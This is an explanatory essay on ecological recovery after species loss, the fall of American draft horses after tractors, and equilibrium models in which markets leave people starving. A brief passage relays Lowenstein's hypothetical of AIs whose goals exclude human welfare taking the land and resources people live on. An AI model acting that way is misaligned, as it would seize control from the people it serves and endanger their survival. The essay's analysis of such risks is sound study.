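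Whether the forest recovered depends on the measure. Enquist and colleagues report that the mix of small and large trees returned to its usual pattern, although no species filled all of the chestnut's roles. Chestnuts had fed wild animals, farm livestock and people, and the tree's loss was associated with the decline of subsistence farming in Appalachia.

Chestnut was also more common in some forests than in others. *Four Centuries of Change in Northeastern United States Forests* (2013) reports that it made up only 3.3% of trees on average in the northeastern United States before European colonisation, and concludes that its former dominance there is often overstated. Forests that lost fewer chestnuts had less to replace, so their survival is weaker evidence that ecosystems can absorb the loss of a dominant species.

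### Recovery after mass extinctions

A forest or desert can draw replacements from nearby. After a worldwide extinction, there may be no nearby population to supply them, so new species have to evolve from the survivors. The most severe case known, at the end of the Permian period about 252 million years ago, destroyed most species in the sea. *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* (2026) reviews estimates of how long the recovery took. The number of marine groups took at least five million years to return to its earlier level. Studies that correct for gaps in the fossil record date the return to the Middle Triassic, but uncorrected fossil counts date it to the Middle Jurassic, tens of millions of years later.

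Ecosystems might have started working normally again before that, if a few surviving species could fill the roles that many once had. This is hard to check because researchers have no standard way to measure ecosystem functioning from fossils. One approach is to count the ways of life the fossils represent, such as burrowing in mud or living attached to rock.

The results do not show a consistent order of recovery. *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* (2025) examines clams and their relatives after the Permian extinction. New genera (groups of closely related species) began to multiply before ecological diversity recovered, in southern China and worldwide. Yet the worldwide range of ways of life shrank little in the extinction, perhaps because generalists had replaced specialists.

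After a later warming event, about 183 million years ago, the species on the sea floor in Spain had changed, but every way of life present before the event was still there, according to *Ocean warming affected faunal dynamics of benthic invertebrate assemblages* (2020). *Extinction cascades, community collapse, and recovery across a Mesozoic hyperthermal event* (2024) reports that in the Cleveland Basin in England, several features of the food web returned to their earlier state after about seven million years, at roughly the same pace as the number of species.

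Whichever recovered first, recovery took millions of years, far too long to help anything alive at the time. The later species descended only from the lineages that survived.

### When a species keeps its place

A species' survival alongside its competitors depends on whether it can increase in number when rare. Suppose a bad winter leaves only a few members of one species while its rivals are at their usual numbers. The species recovers if those few produce more surviving young than are needed to replace them. If they produce fewer, every setback takes the species closer to extinction, and the total across all species can recover without it.

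The Lotka-Volterra competition model, a standard tool in ecology, makes this condition exact. For each of two species:

growth per individual = r × (1 − (own number + a × rival's number) ÷ K)

Here r is the species' maximum growth rate, and K is its carrying capacity, the number its habitat can support when it lives there alone. The competition coefficient a measures how much one member of a rival species slows the species' growth compared with one more member of its own. If a is 1, the two slow growth equally.

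Suppose the first species has a carrying capacity of 100 and the second 150, and that a is 0.9 for both. The first species lives alone at 100 until the second arrives. When the second is rare, it faces competition equal to 0.9 × 100 = 90, below its capacity of 150, so it grows. When the first becomes rare, it faces 0.9 × 150 = 135, above its capacity of 100, so it shrinks. The first species dies out and the second settles at 150, leaving the total population half again as large as it was before.

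Now suppose the two species compete less, so that a is 0.5 for both. When the first species is rare, it faces competition equal to 0.5 × 150 = 75, which is less than 100, so it can recover. The numbers stop changing when both of these are true:

first + 0.5 × second = 100

second + 0.5 × first = 150

The solution is about 33 of the first species and 133 of the second, a total of about 167. Both species persist, and the total is higher than when the second lived alone. But the first species has only a third of the population it had before the second species arrived.

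With these carrying capacities, the first species survives only if a, the rival's effect on it, is below 100 ÷ 150, or about 0.67. Its own carrying capacity stays at 100, so whether it survives depends entirely on the rival. Similarly, the older factories in Caballero and Hammour's model close without becoming any less productive.

Competition can also raise the total by removing members. Tilman describes an extreme case in which plants in a uniform habitat all need the same scarce resource, such as nitrogen. Each species needs some minimum level of it to survive. The species with the lowest minimum uses up so much that the others die out.

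Suppose these minimum levels are spread evenly between 10 and 40 units, and the habitat supplies 50. On average, a single species picked at random takes up 25 units and leaves 25 unused. If five species start together, the most efficient one takes up about 35 on average and leaves 15. If biomass is proportional to uptake, the meadow that started with five species ends with 40% more biomass than the one that started with a single species, even though four of the five have died out. Starting with more species raises the total because it increases the chance of including a very efficient one.

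Tilman calls this a caricature because most real habitats vary from place to place and over time. This variation can give less efficient species a chance to recover. In another of his models, each plant competes best at a particular temperature. Because the temperature keeps changing, no species has the advantage long enough to eliminate the rest, so many persist. The total is much steadier with 12 species than with one, although each species becomes about a third less stable.

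Differences in food, habitat or timing have a similar effect, because they make competitors from another species less harmful than competitors from the same one. Changing conditions can end this protection by strengthening a competitor or removing the refuge that a weaker species depended on. Even a species that can grow when rare may die out by chance if its numbers fall too low.

In 2015, researchers at Portal opened some of the closed plots to kangaroo rats. In plots that had held no rodents, the kangaroo rats recovered in about three months. Where smaller rodents were already established, recovery took about two years, as *Established rodent community delays recovery of dominant competitor following experimental disturbance* (2019) reports. The smaller rodents had probably already used much of the food. They probably weren't driving the kangaroo rats away, since kangaroo rats are the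 dominant competitors. The kangaroo rats regained their place because their population could grow when rare, but even a dominant species recovered more slowly where others were already using its resources.

The chestnut fails the same test for a different reason. Its sprouts die before they can reproduce, so it cannot increase no matter how few trees compete with it or how well the surrounding forest does.

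### Keystone species and collapse

Some species have effects that others cannot replace, which the calculations so far leave out. A keystone species affects its ecosystem far more than its abundance would suggest. *Control of a desert-grassland transition by a keystone rodent guild* (Brown and Heske, 1990) applied this idea to the kangaroo rats at Portal, which influence whether the land is desert or grassland. (A guild is a group of species that live in a similar way.) Removing them therefore affected more than the number of rodents. Chestnuts also shaped their ecosystem, but largely through their size and abundance, and ecologists usually call such a tree a foundation species.

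Neither kind of importance guarantees survival. If a keystone species disappears, the species that depend on it may suffer, but that does not bring it back. A species' importance protects it only if the species that depend on it also help it grow when it is rare. Bees do this for some of the flowers that feed them, but the animals that ate chestnuts could not protect the trees from the fungus.

Losses can also spread. If a prey species dies out, a predator that eats little else may die out too, followed by any species that depended on the predator. Ecologists call this an extinction cascade. Where several species can fill the same role, the others may stop the cascade when one dies out, but each loss leaves fewer of them.

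Marine ecosystems responded differently to the warming event 183 million years ago. On the Spanish sea floor, where the water had kept its oxygen, diversity recovered quickly once temperatures fell. In the Cleveland Basin, the community collapsed and had not returned to its old form even after millions of years. Late in the recovery, its food chains were longer than before the extinction, and its predators fed at higher levels.

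## What happened to the draft horses?

The chestnut lost its place because a fungus kept killing it. Draft horses, which pulled ploughs and wagons, lost theirs without any disease or predator. Their owners bred fewer of them because engines had begun to do the same work for less money.

### How many there were

In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht gives three figures for the United States: 4.3 million horses in 1840, 27.3 million in 1920, and about three million horses and mules on farms by 1960. The 1920 figure probably includes horses in towns and mines, while the 1960 figure leaves them out. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, lists 25.2 million horses and mules in 1920 and 3.1 million in 1960, close to other counts of farm animals. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, an economic history of the tractor, estimate that another 2.13 million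 horses lived outside farms in 1920. Adding this to Kilby's figure for that year gives 27.3 million, the same as Albrecht's.

The mismatch makes little difference, because only 380,000 non-farm horses remained by 1925. On Kilby's figures alone, the number of horses and mules fell by 88% between 1920 and 1960.

The 1840 figure is harder to check, because the first agricultural census was taken that year and Kilby's series starts in 1900, but it is at least plausible. The country had about 17 million people in 1840, so 4.3 million horses would mean one for every four people. In 1910, by Kilby's count, there was one horse or mule for every 3.8 people, so horse numbers had grown roughly in step with the human population.

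The table sets Kilby's counts beside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

### Why machines first raised the demand for horses

Farmers bought horses to plough fields, and merchants hired them to move goods. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that people pay for the horse only because they want what its work produces. Albrecht makes the same point about human workers, writing that restaurants hire waiters to take orders and correct mistakes.

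A machine that takes over part of the work can raise derived demand for the animals or people who do the rest. In a Hoover Institution interview about his paper on the obsolescence of the horse, the historian Matthew Lowenstein says that some people expected canals, railways or even bicycles to replace horses. Railways took over long-distance haulage, but they carried so many more people and goods that the extra demand for short journeys by horse more than made up for the loss. Railway companies also used horses to move carriages around.

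*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how horses that lost one task to a machine were put to other work, until the internal combustion engine became a general substitute for them. As late as 1915, a tractor sales booklet said that farms would always have to keep some horses.

Horses were also getting better at their work, as breeders made farm horses heavier and stronger over the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By 1910, engines had been improving for two centuries while the number of horses grew. But each earlier engine had replaced horses in only a few tasks, so this record was weak evidence of what would happen once an engine could do nearly all of their work.

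### Why the change took forty years

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were enormous. They could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could, and one of the first to power the implement it towed directly from its engine. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling as well.

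Until these improvements were widespread, a farm with a tractor usually needed horses too. In 1940, 23% of American farms had a tractor, and about four-fifths of those farms also kept horses or mules. According to Olmstead and Rhode, most farms could not do without draft animals until the early 1940s.

Falling prices also kept horses in use. As tractors spread, farmers were willing to pay less for horses, and by 1925 a mature horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. Tractors also helped lower the price of feed. A farmer deciding whether to buy a tractor therefore had to weigh it against horses that kept getting cheaper to buy and feed.

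Horse prices fell even in places with hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet prices had halved since 1920 because farms and cities elsewhere were giving up their animals. To reduce the supply of horses in California, Caterpillar dealers there accepted them in part payment for tractors and shipped them to the South.

Feed was getting cheaper along with the horse's work, but horses still did not stay competitive for good. Feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Someone also had to house it, harness it and look after it every day, including days when it did no work. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving farms about 760 million hours a year on animal care, compared with the years around 1920.

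Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the cost of this human labour largely explains the timing. In their model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land at current prices. They have no attachment to old habits and can easily rent what they need. Using actual prices, wages and interest rates, and estimates of how much tractors had improved, the model closely reproduced the slow start and later rush of tractor buying, and tracked the decline of horses reasonably well.

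Farm wages, after inflation, barely changed from 1910 to about 1930. They halved by 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Farmers lost little by spending time on horses while labor was cheap, but the rise in wages made horses unprofitable and helped to displace them.

The model's success does not rule out other obstacles. Olmstead and Rhode think small farms were slower to buy tractors partly because they had more trouble borrowing. The model also takes the price of horses as given, so it does not explain why that price fell.

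### From cheaper work to fewer foals

Suppose a horse does work worth $150 a year and costs $100 a year to feed and look after, so it earns its owner $50 a year. If it can work for ten years, a buyer might pay up to $500 for it, ignoring interest. If raising a foal to working age costs $300, breeding is profitable.

Now suppose tractors reduce the value of the horse's work to $120 a year. After $100 in upkeep, the horse earns only $20 a year and is worth at most $200. No one would spend $300 to raise another for profit, but a farmer who already owns a grown horse still gains by keeping it as long as its work is worth more than $100 a year. Breeding therefore stops before the existing horses become unprofitable to keep.

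Olmstead and Rhode measured the incentive to breed with a ratio they jokingly called "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, a measure economists use for investment in machines and buildings:

Dobbin's q = price of a mature horse ÷ cost of raising one

Breeding pays when the ratio is above 1, and in the example the ratio falls from 1.67 to 0.67. In the records from 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to all horses and mules, by about 7–9%.

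Breeders reacted early. By the mid-1920s, six important states typically had less than a third as many registered breeding males as ten years before. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture's yearbook reported that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than twelve and a half in 1935. Breeding recovered a little in the 1930s, when the Depression slowed the spread of tractors, and then fell again.

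The total number of horses lagged behind this change. In the mid-1920s, animals still supplied most of the pulling power on farms, but they made up only 15–30% of the power farmers were adding. Most working horses had been born when breeding was still profitable.

Few owners seem to have killed their horses when tractors arrived. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940, and only 19,000, or 6%, went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The share rose later but never reached half. These figures exclude animals killed elsewhere, but Olmstead and Rhode also report that many farmers kept their old horses out of affection. The population could shrink by 88% without most horses dying early, because far fewer foals were born.

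### What happened to the farms

Farm output kept growing as the horses disappeared. The area of cropland harvested stayed roughly constant from 1910 to 1960, but total pulling power on farms rose more than fourfold. Farmers could plough and harvest at the right time, which raised yields, and they needed much less of the harvest to feed their animals.

This freed a great deal of land. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. At the peak in 1915, American horses and mules ate crops from about 93 million acres, and by 1960 from only five million. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors increased the cropland available for other uses by about 30%. Farm horses and mules had also grazed another 80 million acres of pasture, most of which went to dairy and beef cattle.

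Many people left farming too. By Manuelli and Seshadri's count, the number of full-time equivalent farm workers fell from 11.67 million in 1910 to 5.97 million in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million workers, and that there were at least 956,000 fewer farms than there would have been without tractors. The extra supply of food probably also lowered prices, which hurt farmers between the wars and led them to press for government support. People who left farming could look for jobs in other industries, but there was almost no other work for horses.

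### Role, numbers and species

Draft horses lost almost all their work. By 1960 animals supplied only 3% of the pulling power on farms. The horse as a species was never in danger, because people found other uses for it. They now keep most American horses for riding, sport and companionship.

Estimates of how far the numbers have recovered vary by source. The farm census counted 3.75 million horses, ponies, donkeys and mules in 2002, but it covers only places that normally produce at least $1,000 of farm goods a year, which leaves out many people who keep a horse or two at home. A veterinary association's survey of households gave 5.1 million in 2001, but may have missed animals kept for breeding, work or competition. The American Horse Council, which lobbies for the horse industry and so had a reason to prefer a large number, estimated 9.2 million in 2003 from a survey of owners. Kilby nevertheless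 considers this estimate the most complete and points out that the other two add up to nearly the same total.

The Mustang Project's *Horses At Risk*, a page from a campaign against horse slaughter, cites an estimate of 6.65 million horses in 2023. Surveys differ too much to safely infer a decline since 2003. By these estimates, today's horse population is between a quarter and a third of the 1920 total.

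Even that recovery in the total number of horses is mostly in breeds other than draft horses. In a Department of Agriculture survey from 1998, draft breeds made up 4.8% of horses, while quarter horses, which people mainly ride, made up about 40%.

In Lowenstein's account, people were fond of horses and still are, but not enough to keep growing feed for 25 million of them on land that could produce something else. Their affection preserved a smaller population that they could afford to keep as a hobby.

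A few horses live without owners. Herds descended from escaped or released animals live on public land in the western states, and Kilby reports that they can double in size every five years where they have no natural predators. They can survive on grass and water without working for people, but only on as much land as people allow them. The federal government limits their numbers to protect that land. In 2006 it aimed for 28,000 wild horses and burros, had about 32,000, and was keeping another 26,000 in holding facilities.

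### Cattle and chickens

Horses declined because the economy stopped needing them. The economy still needs cattle and chickens, but they are better off only in number. The United States had about 70 million cattle in 1920 and about 96 million in 1960, when they grazed much of the old horse pasture. American farms now raise more than nine billion chickens a year for meat.

Most of those chickens live for six or seven weeks, although a chicken can live for several years. Dairy farmers usually send a cow to slaughter when her milk no longer covers her upkeep. The egg industry needs its breed of chicken to continue, but about half the chicks that hatch are male. Hatcheries kill most of the males soon after they hatch, because they lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

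Farmers have a financial reason to keep their animals healthy enough to grow, lay or give milk. Treatment better than that costs money and usually depends on the law, on buyers who will pay more for it, or on the farmer's conscience. Being needed kept these species numerous but gave the individual animals little protection. A retired horse kept as a companion may live much better than a hen that supplies an essential food.

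### From horses to workers

Writers usually trace the comparison between horses and workers to the economist Wassily Leontief. Edwards (2026), in Fortune, reports that Leontief asked in 1983 whether "humans could go the way of horses" as computers took over mental work. Albrecht also dates the worry to the early 1980s, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* says Leontief used the comparison as early as 1966.

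The economic historian Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which British horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. A worker can compete with a cheaper machine by accepting less pay, but only while that pay covers the cost of staying alive.

Lowenstein extends the argument from jobs to survival. He imagines AIs whose own goals do not include human welfare. He argues that such AIs could take the land and other resources people live on without disliking people, just as farmers gave horses' pasture to cattle without disliking the horses. Human owners controlled the resources that horses lived on, so the comparison with AI depends on people first losing that control.

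Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, discusses the speed of the change in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025 that he published that December. He points out that engines improved steadily for two centuries while horses remained in use, and then horses disappeared within a few decades. Chess computers also improved steadily. A human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

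Jones gives an example from his own work. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Anthropic's AI model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions he used to get had stopped, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Jones hopes people will have the two decades horses had, but he expects much less.

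Farm horses declined more slowly than he suggests. He writes that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but Kilby's figures show that the number of horses and mules fell by about 60% over those years. Horses off farms are a better example of a sudden collapse, since their number fell by 89% between 1910 and 1925.

Jones also acknowledges that answering questions was only part of his job. His experience therefore resembles the early years of the tractor, when tractors ploughed but farms still needed horses for other tasks. That period was long partly because engineers took decades to build a tractor that could do the rest. AI developers might need much less time, since one improvement to a model can affect many tasks at once.

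## Does a market equilibrium have to keep everyone in it alive?

The market for draft horses kept working while their numbers collapsed. But horses did not trade in that market, whereas people own things, sell their work and buy their own food. Economists' usual theory of such traders has everyone survive in equilibrium because it assumes that everyone could have stayed alive without trading.

### What the theorems prove

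General equilibrium theory covers all the markets in an economy at once. Its main concept is the Walrasian equilibrium, named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. This is a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market, when households buy what they like best within their budgets, firms maximize profit, and no one is big enough to influence prices.

In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie proved that, under certain conditions, at least one such set of prices exists. Arrow also proved that any Walrasian equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

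A short proof shows that a market equilibrium is efficient. Suppose a different arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new goods must cost more than she can afford, because otherwise she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their present ones, because otherwise they could have had something just as good and spent the savings on something more. The new arrangement would therefore cost more than all the income in the economy. But that income already equals the highest value of goods the economy can supply at those prices, so the new arrangement is impossible. Hammond (1991) points out in *Irreducibility, Resource Relatedness and Survival in Equilibrium with Individual Non-convexities* that the proof needs hardly any assumptions beyond people always wanting a little more of something.

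This proof does not depend on how many people are alive or how much each person has. If one man owned all the food in a village and wanted to eat or store every grain, letting his neighbours starve would be Pareto efficient, because feeding them would make him worse off. A companion theorem shows that, under stronger assumptions, markets can reach almost any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes purchasing power. Whether the market reaches one of the outcomes in which everyone survives depends on what people own at the start.

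### Survival as an assumption

The existence theorem needs a condition on what people own. *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium* (Border, 2000) sets out the typical version, in which each person must start with more of every good than some bundle in their "consumption set". Economists usually define this set to contain only bundles the person could live on. Each person could then stay alive without trading, which is the survival assumption. Since nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off, everyone also survives in the equilibrium.

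Without some such condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Border's simplest example is an economy with one person and one good, where the person needs at least one unit and owns none. In another of his examples, two people can trade shoes, including fractions of a shoe. Ann owns one left shoe, likes left and right shoes equally, and always wants more of both. Ben owns two left shoes and one right shoe, and only wants pairs. Neither kind of shoe can be free, because Ann would then want an unlimited number. But at any positive prices, Ben wants to trade part of his spare left shoe for more of a right one, and he already owns the only right shoe, so no prices balance supply and demand. Nobody's life is at stake in this example, so the condition also serves a purely mathematical purpose by ruling out sudden jumps in what people demand.

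Economists have long known that the condition is unrealistic. A haircut in Paris today and a haircut in Tokyo next year should count as different goods, so everyone would have to be able to supply a little of both. Hammond remarks that this would require people to be everywhere at once and to live for ever. Arrow told Hammond that he and Debreu delayed their 1954 paper until they had found a better alternative. That alternative assumes that everyone has some kind of labour that can always produce more of a good everybody wants. Everyone's labour then earns a positive wage, but that wage may still be too low to live on.

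The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised the problem in 1957. He suggested one "hard-boiled" approach, which was to assume that anyone too poor to stay alive starves at once, and then look for an equilibrium among the survivors. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1993), Coles and Hammond report that they knew of no general model that took this approach, and they built one.

They had a practical reason. People in rich and poor countries die because they cannot afford food, medicine or heating. Freer markets would be the remedy if such deaths came only from monopolies, taxes and other departures from perfect competition, but the case for leaving markets alone is much weaker if people can also die this way under perfect competition.

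The model treats survival as an additional good. Everyone starts with it, prefers it to any amount of food, and cannot buy or sell it. People live and can work if they get at least a subsistence amount of food, and otherwise die without supplying any labour. Land outlasts its owner, so someone who owns too little land to survive still rents it out and eats what the rent buys before dying.

### A farming economy in which half the people starve

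Coles and Hammond illustrate the model with a farming economy. One unit of land and one unit of labour together make one unit of food, and neither can replace the other. Each person can supply 4 units of labour and needs 1 unit of food to live. There are 2 units of land per head, but 60% of people own none and the other 40% own 5 units each. People want as much food as they can get and do not mind working for it.

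The land can produce 2 units of food per head, twice what each person needs. But if everyone lived, they would offer 4 units of labour per head, and the land can only use 2. Workers would compete for jobs and drive the wage to zero, leaving the landless unable to buy food.

Let the price of food be 1. Competition between farms removes any profit, so the cost of the inputs equals the price:

wage + rent = 1

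A landless person who supplies 4 units of labour can buy 1 unit of food only if the wage is at least 0.25. The equilibrium wage cannot be higher than this, because all the landless could then afford to live, and the labour supply would be twice what the land could use. It cannot be lower either, because all the landless would then die, and the landowners could supply only 1.6 units of labour per head of the original population. Farms would be short of workers and would bid the wage up.

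The wage therefore settles at exactly 0.25 and the rent at 0.75. The labour market balances when half of the original population is alive, because half the people supplying 4 units each gives the 2 units that the land needs. In general,

share who die = 1 − (labour the land can use ÷ labour everyone could supply)

which here is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. All the landowners survive, as does one in six of the landless, and the rest of the landless starve. Each surviving landless person eats 1 unit. Each landowner earns 1 unit from work and 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 from rent, and eats 4.75.

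The landless who die differ from those who live only in not having found work. Economists call this a compensated equilibrium, in which people who can only just afford something may have to go without it. Coles and Hammond show that if people's needs vary enough, those who need slightly more food are the ones who die, and the result is an ordinary Walrasian equilibrium. The remaining landless can earn enough to survive because there are now so few of them, much as a species persists if it can grow when rare.

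Total output is the same as if nobody had died, and output per survivor has doubled from 2 units to 4. Someone who judged this economy by either figure would see no sign of a disaster.

The outcome is also Pareto efficient. All the land is in use, so more workers would not produce more food, and the landless survivors have nothing to spare. Saving the people who starve would therefore take 1.25 units of food from each landowner, leaving the landowners worse off. The starving could not do better by leaving the market and farming for themselves, because they have no land. Coles and Hammond quote the economist Joan Robinson, who wrote in 1946, "The hidden hand will always do its work, but it may work by strangulation." They conclude that this kind of starvation is not a market failure in the usual sense, since the theorems' results all still hold.

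Even a full-time job may not pay enough to live on. Suppose that 20% of people own no land, 40% own half a unit each, and 40% own 4.5 units each, so that the average is still 2. The model's formulas now give a wage of 1/7 and a rent of 6/7. A smallholder in full-time work earns 4/7 of a unit of food in wages and 3/7 in rent, which is just enough to live on. A landless worker would earn only the 4/7 in wages, so all the landless die. Three-quarters of the smallholders die too, because there are not enough jobs for them. Smallholders can work for less than a landless person needs because they also receive rent.

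A machine that needs little upkeep would undercut the landless in the same way. Suppose the landowners in the original example could get a unit of labour from a machine for 0.2 units of food. The wage would fall to 0.2 units, a landless person could earn at most 0.8, and none of the landless would survive. Each landowner would eat 4.8 units, slightly more than before.

The amount of land also matters. With more than 4 units of land per head, there would be more than people could farm, so land would be free, the wage would be 1, and everyone would eat 4 units of food, no matter who owned the land. They would have the same needs and abilities as the people in the example, but all of them would live because their labour would be scarce.

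### Taxes, land reform and food subsidies

A government could keep everyone alive in the original example by taxing land rent at 50% and sharing the money equally. With everyone alive, labour is plentiful again, so the wage falls to zero and the rent rises to 1. The tax raises 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of food per head, which is exactly what each person needs. Each landowner also keeps half of their 5 units of rent, and so eats 3.5 units. The government could instead use the tax to buy food and give each person 1 unit.

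Land reform would also work. If everyone had 2 units of land, each person could grow and eat 2 units of food.

| | Free market | Rent tax of 50%, shared equally | Equal land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food produced, per head of the original population | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of people who survive | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Food for each person who began without land | 1 with work, 0 without | 1 | 2 |
| Food for each original landowner | 4.75 | 3.5 | 2 |

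All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, and all three produce the same amount of food. They differ only in who gets it.

The result for the rent tax depends on people not minding work. At a wage of zero, farms still need some landless people to work, but those who do get only the payment that everyone gets, so real people might refuse. Coles and Hammond report essentially the same results in another model, where people choose how much to work. In that model, redistribution saved more people than a welfare programme paid for by an income tax, because the income tax discouraged work.

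A food subsidy, by contrast, leaves the same number of people starving in this economy. Suppose the government pays half the price of all food and covers the cost with a tax on rent. Shoppers have the same incomes as before and farms cannot grow any more food, so shoppers still pay 1 for each unit. Farms now receive 2, with 1 from the shopper and 1 from the government. They compete for land until all the extra money goes into rent, which rises from 0.75 to 1.75. The government taxes away 1 of that to pay for the subsidy, so landowners keep 0.75, as before, and the wage is still 0.25.

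This result depends on the fixed technology. If farms could use more workers on the same land, a tax that made land more expensive relative to labour could lead them to hire more people. A subsidy might then help, or at least change the outcome. But it would still do little for someone with no income, who could not pay even half price. The shared rent tax works because it gives people an income whether or not anyone wants their labour.

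### When everyone survives

The survival assumption is stronger than necessary, and in 1959 McKenzie proposed a weaker condition, which he called irreducibility. In an irreducible economy, however the people are divided into two groups, each group can supply something the other wants. This helps to prove that an equilibrium exists, but it does not ensure that everyone survives in it. In the farming example, landowners want some of the landless people's labour, but most of the landless still die.

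McKenzie and others therefore developed a version that guarantees survival, and Hammond generalised it. It requires that each group can supply something the others want enough to pay for that group's subsistence, and that the economy as a whole can keep everyone alive with something to spare.

The reasoning is similar to the proof of efficiency. Suppose the members of some group could not earn more than the cost of staying alive. By the condition, the group could offer the others a package of goods and services, take its own subsistence in return, and leave the others better off. At equilibrium prices, the others have already bought the best they can afford, so a trade can make them better off only if what they receive is worth more than what they give up. The group's package is therefore worth more than its subsistence. At least some of its members could sell their part of the package, buy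 what they need and have money left over, which contradicts the assumption.

The farming example fails this test. If the landless did no work, the landowners would farm 1.6 units of land per head of the original population, leave the rest idle, and eat 4 units of food each. With the landless people's help, they can farm all 2 units. The landless can therefore add at most 0.4 units to output, but keeping them all alive takes 0.6. Even if they formed a union and kept everything their work added, a third would starve. The landowners would also be better off trading with no one than paying the rent tax, since they would eat 4 units instead of 3.5. The landless depend on the law for their survival here, because what they can sell is worth less than the food they need.

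Making the economy richer does not necessarily help. Even if each landowner had a hundred units of food, the landless would still need something to offer in exchange for it. The condition must also hold for every possible group, so it is not enough for people to be worth employing on average.

The example is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Its landowners want only food, so the landless have only farm labour to sell. If each landowner were willing to give up a little more than 1.25 units of food for music, cooking or company, the landless could earn enough to live on by providing these. In practice, this would depend on how much landowners wanted such services from the landless, and on whether anyone else could supply them more cheaply.

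Coles and Hammond also consider whether private charity would feed the destitute. In the model it would not, because people care only about their own consumption. In reality many people do care about others, but each donor may hope that someone else will pay, and the cost falls on the most generous. Coles and Hammond therefore doubt that charity alone would be enough.

Coles and Hammond's main reservation is that their model is static. It shows which prices balance supply and demand, but not what happens over time. Hunger usually kills people gradually, often by making them vulnerable to disease. In a famine, crops fail, prices rise fast and whole villages leave in search of food. Coles and Hammond think a dynamic model would be much more complicated without greatly changing their conclusions about whether an equilibrium with starvation can exist and be efficient.

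That seems reasonable for showing that such an equilibrium is possible, but less so for judging how often it would occur. Over time, landowners might clear more land or invent ways to use more labour, and landless people might learn other trades or move away. Landless people might also sell what little they own to get through a bad month, and then be unable to earn a living. The static model also cannot address Thomas Malthus's concern that saving people today only leads to a larger and hungrier population tomorrow. Coles and Hammond reply that people who become moderately prosperous tend to have fewer children.

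### Entitlements and the Bengal famine

Coles and Hammond wrote their paper for a book in honour of Amartya Sen, who had criticised the survival assumption in his work on famines. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) starts by observing that starvation means some people do not have enough food, which is a separate matter from whether there is enough food in total. He therefore looks at each person's entitlement, the goods they can obtain from what they own, earn or are legally due.

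A labourer, for example, owns her ability to work. She can sell her labour for a wage and use the wage to buy rice. If no exchange open to her yields enough food, she will starve unless someone gives her some. This can happen when a failed harvest makes rice expensive, but also when there is as much rice as ever. She may lose her job, her wage may rise more slowly than prices, or other people may get richer and buy more. Sen is describing the rules by which people come to own things, not claiming that those rules are fair.

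People with similar incomes can therefore face very different risks. Sen compares a labourer who works for money with a share-cropper, who farms someone else's land and keeps part of the crop. In an ordinary year the labourer may have the safer income. But if a cyclone destroys part of every crop, some labourers may lose their jobs, while each share-cropper still gets a share of the smaller harvest. The share-cropper can also eat that rice instead of buying it at famine prices.

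Sen's best-known case is the 1943 famine in Bengal, a province of British India, which killed between two and three million people by most estimates. Japan had conquered neighbouring Burma the year before, and officials feared an invasion. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes how they seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, which ruined many fishermen and boatmen, and removed rice from several coastal districts. In Calcutta, where up to a million workers produced more than half of India's war supplies, the government prioritised feeding people in essential jobs, and in December 1942 it seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city.

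Sen argued that Bengal had enough food in 1943 to feed everyone. One of his critics reports in *Professor Sen's version* that Sen calculated at least 11% more food was available than in 1941, when there was no famine. On his account, wartime spending raised some people's incomes and the price of food, and people whose incomes had not kept up could no longer buy enough. Speculation made this worse, because traders held back rice, expecting its price to rise further.

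A rough calculation shows how little the poorest could buy. *Professor Sen's explanations examined* cites surveys made between 1936 and 1942 in which 3,212 of 15,409 families, about a fifth, spent 10 rupees a month or less. These families had 3.7 members on average. In July 1943 the government opened a shop in Calcutta that sold the very poor about two pounds of rice for 6 annas (there were 16 annas to the rupee). If a family still had only 10 rupees a month and spent all of it on rice at that shop, each member would have had less than half a pound a day. Ó Gráda estimates that even a normal harvest provided only about a pound a day for an adult man, which was barely enough to live on.

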